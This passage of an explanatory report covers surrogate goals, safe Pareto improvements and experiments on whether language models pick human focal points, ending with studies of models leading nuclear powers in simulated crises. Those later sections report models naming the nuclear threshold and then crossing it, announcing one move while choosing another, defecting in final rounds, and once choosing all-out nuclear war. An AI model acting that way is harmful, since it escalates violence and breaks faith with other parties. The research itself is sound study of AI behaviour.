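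They reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. Then either the assumption doesn't apply, or the parliaments have to translate the context along with the options. This is a reasonable way to protect the theorem, but it means the designer of a surrogate has to preserve both the payoffs and whatever made one outcome stand out in the original conflict.

### What one side can simply announce

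Schelling noticed that a one-sided proposal can coordinate two parties if each knows that the other has heard it. Suppose one of his parachutists has a radio that can send but not receive. If that parachutist announces that he will wait at the house, the other has to walk there, even if that is unfair and the house isn't the most obvious place on the map.

An announcement can likewise settle which surrogate to use. Alice can choose something as arbitrary as her platinum sphere, as long as Bob hears about it and believes her. He doesn't need to agree or adopt a goal of his own.

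Agreeing on a surrogate is harder when several people are potential targets. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a threat to make one object influences only one person, while a threat to kill Alice still influences the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. The relatives therefore need to share a surrogate, but people whose goals overlap only partly may want different ones, so that they don't lose resources to threats aimed at others. Baumann thought the ideal was a mapping from goals to surrogates that kept similar goals close together and different goals far apart. Agents might still gain by departing from it, for example by choosing a rare surrogate that attracts fewer threats. The targets are therefore in a mixed-motive game with one another, even if each could reach agreement with Bob by announcing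 a surrogate.

Alice can also announce a rate of exchange, such as treating $100 burned like $100 spent on ads. But she can't decide what the ads cost Bob, and she may not know. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt him, including through damage to his reputation and the reactions of third parties. This private information makes it hard to keep a surrogate neutral while ensuring that threats move to it.

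Suppose Bob owns the local newspaper and can run the ads for $40. He won't burn $100 when the ads cost him only $40. To attract his threats, Alice's agent would have to take burning slightly less than $40 as seriously as the full campaign. But then a rival without a newspaper could also threaten her for less, and would earn about $93 on average instead of $75. Some rivals who would have left her alone might start making threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats private information, such as Bob's costs, as one of two main obstacles to the idea.

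Alice sets the rate alone, and Bob accepts or rejects it by choosing which threat to make. They don't have to arrive at the same number independently, as two commanders must when they draw lines on a map. But a badly chosen rate will leave the real threat in place or attract new ones.

Some SPIs require instructions from both sides, and Aliceland and Bobbesia need theirs to match. Oesterheld and Conitzer also give an example in which one side's instruction is enough. Two owners each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The robots share a resource that the second robot manages and the first is tempted to steal. By default, the first robot steals and the second guards the resource closely, which makes both less productive. If the robots choose the same project, the owners get 2 and 4 from one project or 4 and 2 from the other. If they choose different projects, each owner gets 1.

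The first owner can forbid her robot to steal and tell it to value each combination of projects as it would have if theft and guarding were still possible. The second robot sees this instruction and stops guarding, because guarding now only wastes effort. The choice between projects keeps the same structure, but the real payoffs rise to 3 and 5 or 5 and 3 if the robots match, and to at least 2 for each owner if they don't. The second owner doesn't have to announce or commit to anything.

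An owner who alone can make binding announcements could try to get more by committing her robot to the project that pays her 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other owner may already be committed to resisting such tricks, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation for resisting coercion. Neither motive is a reason to resist an announcement that leaves the other owner better off. Such an announcement therefore has an advantage over the parachutist's broadcast, which leaves the listener with the long walk.

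Announcements can also conflict. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either knows what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but that would invite the other to demand more. A one-sided proposal can substitute for salience only if one side speaks first and the other hears the proposal before committing.

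### Choosing between improvements

The desert game has only one useful SPI of the type described. Other games have several, sometimes exponentially many, and they benefit the players differently. Suppose the countries could also tell their commissions to bargain with harmless tokens and then carry out an agreed outcome whenever the tokens indicate war. They might replace war with a division worth 1 to each country, give the desert to Aliceland for payoffs of 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, or give it to Bobbesia with those payoffs reversed. Both countries would prefer any of these to war, which gives each −3. But Aliceland prefers the second and Bobbesia the third, and if each insists, they may still end up at war.

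This is the SPI selection problem. Choosing between safe improvements could be as hard as the original bargain, which would make SPIs pointless. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the difficulty but reply that a player can benefit without solving it, by being "dove-ish" and accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In the desert game with tokens, a compliant Aliceland would get at least 0 where it would have got −3. It would give up at most 2 compared with its favourite replacement for the war.

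The reply shows that less is at stake in choosing an SPI than in the original bargain. A country that yields in the bargain may lose the desert, while one that yields over the SPI keeps its original bargaining position and gives up only part of the saving from avoiding war. But the reply doesn't fully solve the coordination problem. If both countries wait to accept the other's proposal, neither makes one, and a country that expects the other to be compliant has an incentive to propose its own favourite.

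### A minimum that needs no agreement on an improvement

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution that doesn't require either side to accept whatever the other proposes. Its players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may submit a program that always chooses their favourite slot, because they think the other's program will probably accept that slot. If both do this, they both get 0.

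A renegotiation program adds another stage to a default program, which can bargain as aggressively as its owner likes. When two renegotiation programs meet, each works out what their defaults would do. If the outcome would be inefficient, meaning that one player could do better without hurting the other, each program proposes an improvement. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The assistants could use this method to replace every clash with the third slot, giving each principal 1 instead of 0.

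This still requires the proposals to match. To make a match easier, each program can propose a set of outcomes it would accept, and a shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose the first program would accept its favourite slot, worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, and any outcome that gives neither player more than that. The second program likewise would accept its own favourite, worth 1 and 3, and any outcome that gives neither player more than that. The overlap includes the third slot, so both players get 1 without either program having to accept the other's favourite.

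Each player's guaranteed payoff is the worst that player gets in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The paper calls the pair of these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In a conflict over territory, a side's guaranteed payoff would typically be what it gets if it gives in completely to the other's demands. The guarantee therefore rules out a war that leaves a side worse off than surrender would have, but it doesn't ensure that anyone gets a fair share.

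Players offer only this minimum because offering more could encourage the other side to hold out. Suppose the first player's fallback were a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 on average to each player. The second player would then do better to hold out for the coin toss than to accept the first slot for a payoff of 1. A fallback worth 1 gives the second player no such incentive. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well in expectation by making this fallback available. They also show that the guarantee can't generally be raised, because players may hold beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

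Each program's set must also depend on the other program's set. If the first program always included the third slot, the shared rule might pick it even against an opponent who would accept something better for the first player. The program therefore adds this fallback only when the players would otherwise do worse.

The players still need to use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is a pure coordination problem, because players can adjust their sets to get the same results under any rule. If one player names a rule, they argue, the others will accept it because they have no reason to prefer another. A focal point or a one-sided announcement should work best on problems like this, where the players have nothing to disagree about.

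The result depends on strong assumptions. The players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read the code exactly. When two options seem equally good to them, they choose the one that leaves more room for agreement. The shared rule must not make anyone worse off when players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback.

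DiGiovanni has since raised doubts about that last assumption. The published program offers its fallback to any opponent that can renegotiate, including one that has become more aggressive because the fallback exists. Withholding the fallback from such opponents seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni says this fix still needs formal confirmation. An opponent might also respond to a crude fact about a program, such as whether it uses SPIs at all, rather than to the details of its code.

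Agents may also demand more in the bargaining before an SPI if they expect it to make conflict less harmful, much as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that would rule this out. An agent could make the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the SPI, or the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the opponent would refuse. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent from everybody because it expects most opponents to use SPIs, when it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that this opponent would not. Researchers haven't settled which condition opponents should insist on.

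### Trying surrogate goals in language models

The theory assumes that a designer can make an agent treat two threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether this is possible with language models. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money.

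They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. In a separate prompt, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In a third, it responds to the rewritten version.
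- **Three steps with a trained translator:** this works the same way, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Separating the steps keeps the knowledge that the threat is harmless from affecting the final response. When the model decides whether to give in, its input contains only rumours about a restaurant. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response must follow the same pattern as before.

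The main measure compared the model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change with its original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat. The researchers estimated these chances from 20 responses per scenario and averaged the squared differences, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

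The researchers also tested whether the surrogate interfered with other decisions. For example, an agent that hates burning money might waste effort campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money was at risk but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The three-step method did best overall because it intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat.

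The models' ordinary behaviour caused some of the difficulties. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because they already treated every threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. The researchers suggest that people in the training text seldom make threats without a reason, so a model may infer that the victim must care about the pizzas. They had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied responses and stop the models giving in to pointless threats. Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it, so the researchers had to specify that they meant it literally.

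The experiment used older models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and it refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models may well do better on all of these measures. But the experiment tested only how the target responds. No threatener chose between spreading rumours and burning money, so it doesn't show that threateners would switch to the surrogate.

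Each scenario also had an obvious surrogate for the ordinary threat, and the model could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Alice's agent might answer Bob's negative ads with an advertising campaign of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also draw in a third party who would ignore the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each type of threat.

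### A surrogate needs a scale

Schelling held that a tacit limit must differ in kind from its alternatives. The same is true of a surrogate in one respect, because both sides must be able to tell whether a threat is aimed at it. The models' confusion over "burning money" shows that a category can seem clear and still have uncertain boundaries.

A surrogate must also match the real stake in degree. Baumann argued that a single platinum sphere was a poor choice for this reason. Bob can't make the threat bigger once he has threatened to make the sphere, so if he wants to put more pressure on Alice, he may add a threat to her life. If she minds larger spheres more, he can threaten a larger sphere instead. The surrogate must also stay matched to the real stake as circumstances change. Better mining might make platinum cheap, and a threat that was once as hard for Bob to carry out as the real one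 would become easier.

This seems to put surrogates in the class of arrangements that Schelling thought enemies couldn't reach tacitly. Agents can partly get around this because one side can announce the scale and some scales have an obvious point on them. Oesterheld and colleagues set the amount burned equal to the cost of the original threat, and equality stands out as an even split of $100 does. An agent could also follow the rule "respond exactly as you would have responded to the real threat", which is simple to state but covers threats of every size. The parliaments in the desert game did this when they told their commissions to treat a harmless clash as if it were war.

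Equality is no longer enough when the two sides' costs differ or are private. If Alice needs to treat $40 burned like an ordinary $100 campaign, $40 doesn't stand out from $38 or $45, so she and Bob would be unlikely to settle on it without communicating.

The same difficulty affects proposals to replace a whole war. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a lottery for disputed territory in which each side's chance of winning equals the chance that it would have won the war. The rule is simple, but the two sides must also agree on the probability. If one government puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent and the other puts it at 50, they still have to bargain over which number to use.

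## Whether language models pick the same focal points as people

Language models learn from writing by people who largely share a sense of what is obvious, so they may pick up that sense. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name a positive number. When any number would do, the most common answer was 7, and only about 6 per cent of answers were 1. When each model had to match another model, 79 per cent of answers were 1. Schelling's respondents made the same shift from favourite numbers to 1.

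But two models can also make the same choice for reasons that people wouldn't find meaningful, such as both picking the first or middle item on a list. Two copies of the same model have the same biases, so they may often match even if they can't tell what people would find obvious. A model that always matches its own copy may still fail to match a model from another developer, or a person.

### Copies, other models and people

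Ballestero and colleagues asked the 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. The questions came with no list of options, so list order could not affect the answers. Some participants simply answered, some tried to match a partner of their own kind (person or model), and others tried to differ from their partner. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

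| | Simply answering | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model matched more than twice as often as people. But they already agreed 58 per cent of the time when they weren't trying to match, and trying added only 14 percentage points, against 17 for people. Most of the copies' advantage therefore came from their existing similarity, which made it harder for them to choose differently when they had to. The row for different models includes some pairs from the same developer, so models from separate developers may agree a little less often than that figure.

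None of these figures measures whether a model would match a person, but the answers suggest that it often would not. When trying to match, people and models had the same most common answer to only four of the 12 questions (the answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty). People most often chose New York, the letter A and the number 2, while models most often chose Paris, E and 1. Asked for a car maker, 47 per cent of people said Ford and 23 per cent said Toyota, but 98 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota. At those rates, two models would match about 96 per cent of the time and two people about 30 per cent, but a person and a model only about 23 per cent.

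People can also use circumstances that a model doesn't share. The human participants chose November most often, probably because they answered in late November, while the models chose January. Enemies also rely on recent shared experience, such as where last month's bombing stopped, which a model can use only if somebody tells it.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each set had 14 questions, asked with the same three instructions (pick, guess or coordinate). The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. They tested more than 20 models but based their main analysis on seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

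When asked only to pick an answer, the seven models matched one another more often than people did. Their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family gave less varied answers and so matched more often. Random choice scores about 1 on the scaled coordination index. When coordinating on the Nottingham questions, people averaged 2.18, three Llama models averaged 2.50 and two Qwen models averaged 2.14.

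The models did worst where people drew on ordinary social knowledge. When asked to pick the same time from Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

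Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing each other's choice mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. As with the wavy block, this property helps only if the partner notices it.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.2, to sort the answers by what might have made them stand out. On the Nottingham questions, people's choices reflected several features, while GPT-oss-120B's were concentrated on central options, which have the others arranged evenly around them. A preference for the centre helps when splitting $100 but not when choosing between prizes. The result depends on which options GPT-5.2 classed as central, and people might have classed some differently.

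Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than for people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. These figures understate the drop for a person paired with the model, because many pairs drawn from a mixed group consist of two people or two copies of the model. If the copies matched each other about as often as people did, that drop would be about twice as large.

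### Cultural prompts and longer reasoning

Aharon and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. Encouraging models to choose the option most unlike the others had little effect overall, as did listing four features that can make an option stand out. The third change was to ask for a culturally relevant choice and tell the model, for example, that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham. With this prompt, the models matched one another at least as often as people did. On one question, they chose Saturday night almost every time, which raised their score to 4.74.

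The cultural prompt added local details, but it also described the partner as human, whereas the ordinary prompt had described the partner as another language model. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing that the partner was human. But Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they were playing another person made no significant difference to how often their answers agreed, which suggests that the local details mattered too. The cultural prompt also worked less well for matching people than for matching other models. It reduced the mixed group's shortfall on the Nottingham questions from 0.87 to 0.49.

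A group of people and a group of models could each coordinate well on the same question but rarely match each other. When offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people tended to choose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, and the cultural prompt did not help. The prompt to choose the most unusual option raised the models' score to 2.86, almost the same as the people's 2.88, but the models were choosing Ontario, the only option outside the United States.

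Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The GPT-oss models sometimes coordinated worse at higher reasoning settings. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first item on a list that the researchers had shuffled. With the cultural prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a distinction that its partner won't use. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models matched about as often as other models, though they were better at giving different answers when that was the task.

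An appendix to Aharon and colleagues' paper charts the results of three frontier models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The main analysis excluded them because their full reasoning isn't visible. The appendix doesn't break down their answers by question, so other experiments provide better evidence about recent models.

### Models from different developers

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal online test, gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The models did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where Paris was the common answer, and worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 had the highest average, 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four.

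Coordination is harder when no option stands out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can signal to him, without losing points, by turning on a light or leaving it off. They jointly earn 10 points if Bob then guesses the animal correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees them a total of 5. Signalling earns more on average only if Bob is more than 75% likely to understand the signal.

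In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither meaning of "light on" was inherently better, then chose it to mean cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted "light on" as naturally meaning dog. Gemini coordinated well with a copy of itself because it used the same code every time, but pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

Knowing that its partner was a copy could make a model do worse. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that it was playing an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than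 GPT-5.2.

Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When asked to write programs to play the game, several models used alphabetical order to decide what the light meant. That order puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German, so two agents reading the game in different languages could follow the same rule and reach opposite codes.

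In another game, players could match on a lever with a slightly higher payoff or on one marked by a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, so the two models' programs would not have matched each other.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving models a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall. But in some other games, the instruction made them choose the safe option even when they could have established a convention as they played. This approach also requires developers to agree on the instruction beforehand, which rivals may not do.

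### When the players prefer different matches

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having each play copies of itself without communicating. In one example, which has the same payoffs as Schelling's heads-or-tails game, both copies chose option A. One player received 3 and the other 2, whereas each would average 1.20 by randomising.

Copies of the same model did not always coordinate well. The researchers scored each game so that 0 was the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 was the best joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 on three types of game, including one in which the players preferred different matches. On that type, some smaller open-weight models scored far below 0, and one reached −0.88. Identical reasoning can be a disadvantage there because both copies may go for their own larger prize. Most of the open-weight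 models did even worse in games with two teams and four to six agents in total, especially when there were three options. The researchers did not test the frontier models in teams because of the cost.

Aharon and colleagues used a bargaining game that is closer to dividing territory. Two players have positions on a nine-by-nine board, with discs of different values between and around them. Each player separately assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The researchers compared the models' choices with those 93 students had made in an earlier experiment, so they could calculate what a model and a person would have earned together.

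Two people earned a total of about 51 points, while a person and GPT-oss-120B earned about 61. The model and the person rarely disagreed about who should get a disc. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned a total of 66 or 76 with a human partner, depending on which side it played.

GPT-oss-120B could have earned more by claiming every disc. A program that did so earned 37 to 40 points against people, compared with the model's 29 to 34, although it left its human partners with negative scores. When told to maximise its own payoff, the model did not find this strategy and earned slightly less than before. Its cooperative play therefore doesn't show that it would leave the other player's discs alone if it had found that taking them earned more.

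Human partners scored much higher with the larger model, averaging about 32 points with GPT-oss-120B and 19 with GPT-oss-20B. The two models' own scores were almost the same. Longer reasoning again did not reliably improve results.

### One word before acting

Models can coordinate much better if they can communicate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* with a stag hunt, a game in which working together earns the most points but is risky. Four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3 each. A player should therefore expect more points from hunting the stag only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will hunt it too.

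Without communication, groups of four models from different families never cooperated, while groups with two models from each of two families cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time. When each player could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent in the four-family groups and 100 per cent in the two-family groups. The most common word was "stag". The two-family groups may have done better without communication because models from the same family behave alike, but they also had only two families to coordinate instead of four.

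A word is enough in the stag hunt because someone who persuades the others to hunt the stag has no reason to hunt a hare. Talk helped less when players could gain by exploiting each other. In a second game, four players could contribute tokens to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The players could then pay to punish one another. Communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of players who had signalled that they would cooperate. When the pot was multiplied by 4, communication led to full contributions and higher earnings.

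*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested communication in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, using a game in which players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones. When models could exchange messages, Llama 4 Maverick earned the same or more in Vietnamese, but often slightly less in English and Arabic. GPT-4o's coordination improved more over ten rounds without messages than with them. The results varied widely and came from relatively few runs, so they are weak evidence about any one language. But they give no reason to expect that communication will help models coordinate as easily when their interests conflict as it does in a stag hunt.

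### From cars and colours to limits in war

These tasks test whether agents single out the same option, which they would also have to do to share a limit in war. Models that fail on a question about prizes or car makers might still recognise a river or a ban on gas as a limit. People have written at length about borders and nuclear weapons, usually as things that set limits. But they have also written a great deal about Ford and Toyota, and people and models still favoured different car makers.

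Aharon and colleagues used records of 65 missing hikers and asked two frontier models whether each hiker had been found at an obvious place to search, such as a trail junction, stream crossing or shoreline. GPT-5.5 said yes in 36 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19, so they disagreed about at least 17 of the places, even though they saw the same maps. Two commanders relying on different models might likewise disagree about which terrain features are obvious.

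None of these experiments used Schelling's prize exercise, which would test recognition more directly. Researchers could give it to people and to models from several developers and see whether their rules for nuclear weapons matched. Like most of the games above, it would not test restraint.

Language models can coordinate about equally well but differ widely in how often they hold back from taking an advantage. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. All the models had coordination scores between 0.62 and 0.85. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling among OpenAI's smaller models from 50.3 per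 cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rising among Google's Flash models.

Some models cooperated only while betrayal could still bring retaliation. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

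## Whether AI models that recognise a threshold also stop at it

Researchers have had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. A model can name a limit in its written reasoning and then decide whether to cross it, so these experiments can distinguish recognising a limit from stopping at it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment of this kind from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for different nations. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

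### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a later simulation that recorded much more of the models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers with roughly Cold War arsenals. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

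The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, but Payne had given each one a hidden number. All-out conventional war was 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. To simulate accidents, the game randomly moved between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side responsible knew it was a mistake.

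### A line that the models named and crossed

Payne found that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind. One of Claude's moves, for example, was meant to shock the enemy "before nuclear thresholds are crossed". Yet 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21) reached tactical nuclear use, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic strikes (attacks on targets such as major cities). The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, with a game against its own copy counted as two appearances.

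| | Nuclear signals | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures somewhat overstate how far the models meant to escalate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened by accident after it chose a less severe action, so accidents may explain some of the tactical strikes too. The "tactical use" column also includes any model that threatened cities, even if it had not fired a weapon. But the models often chose tactical strikes deliberately and wrote out their reasons.

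Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of those at or above the tactical threshold, though a table in Payne's appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

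The evidence that the models recognised the nuclear threshold is weaker than the evidence that they used nuclear weapons. It consists mainly of extracts from their reasoning, and the label "Limited Nuclear Use" on one of their options had already marked the line for them. In a blog post about the same games, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne wrote that the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as "just another rung" on the ladder. This could still be consistent with the finding that they saw a difference in kind, because a model may know that a tactical nuclear strike belongs in a different category from shelling and still give the difference little weight when it chooses.

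The models were much less likely to start an all-out nuclear war. Claude often threatened cities but never went further, and GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war on purpose. Gemini chose it once, after a briefing that said striking first would probably ensure its survival while hesitating risked annihilation. The limit the models kept to in practice was therefore closer to McNamara's proposal to spare cities than to the rule against using nuclear weapons that governments have followed since 1945.

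### What the scoring rewarded

Payne's scoring gave the models a reason to cross the first line. Suppose a model's opponent chooses all-out conventional war, worth 100. If the model does the same, neither side gains ground. If it fires a tactical nuclear weapon, worth 450, it gains ground in proportion to the difference of 350. If the opponent fires one too, the model breaks even, whereas it would have lost ground by staying at 100. So on any one turn, firing is better for territory than staying conventional, whatever the opponent does. Players in Isoni and colleagues' experiment who could claim every disc without penalty were in a similar position.

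If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, conventional forces shrank by about 23 per cent a turn, and any nuclear-level action might escalate by accident. But civilian deaths did not count in the victory conditions.

Another rule increased the reward for crossing the threshold. A threat to destroy cities counted as only 350 until one side had used a tactical weapon, and as 850 or 950 afterwards, so a side's strongest threats could win much territory only after that first use. With this rule, Payne wanted to preserve the difference between threatening nuclear war and fighting one. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw how territory shifted after each turn, and GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric".

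Deadlines further increased the disadvantage of restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won six of eight games. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", then fired a tactical weapon and won.

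The deadlines may not explain all of this change, because the scenarios that had them differed in other ways. In one, a model that used nuclear weapons was following a strong hint in its instructions. The model read that its opponent meant to overthrow its government, and that the nuclear taboo existed "for good reason" but the model had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation.

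*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a different game, in which two models build up forces that the other can't fully see and a nuclear launch can win outright. In all 46 matches won by a nuclear launch, the winner launched once, on the deciding turn, and the loser never launched. The loser had no warning that a weapon was on its way, so the winner had little reason to fear retaliation.

### Crises without an assigned goal

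In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) saw much more restraint, although they had expected the escalation that Rivera and Payne reported. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words.

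In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which gave it a slight advantage. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

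League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation. Their comparison supports this, because they say the objective was what they changed before the third version. The comparison also suggests that models can choose a nuclear strike without a menu that lists it. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also acknowledge that their first two versions differed from Payne's games in at least two ways, the lack of assigned goals and the freely written moves, and that they don't know which mattered.

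### Text, goals, menus and roles

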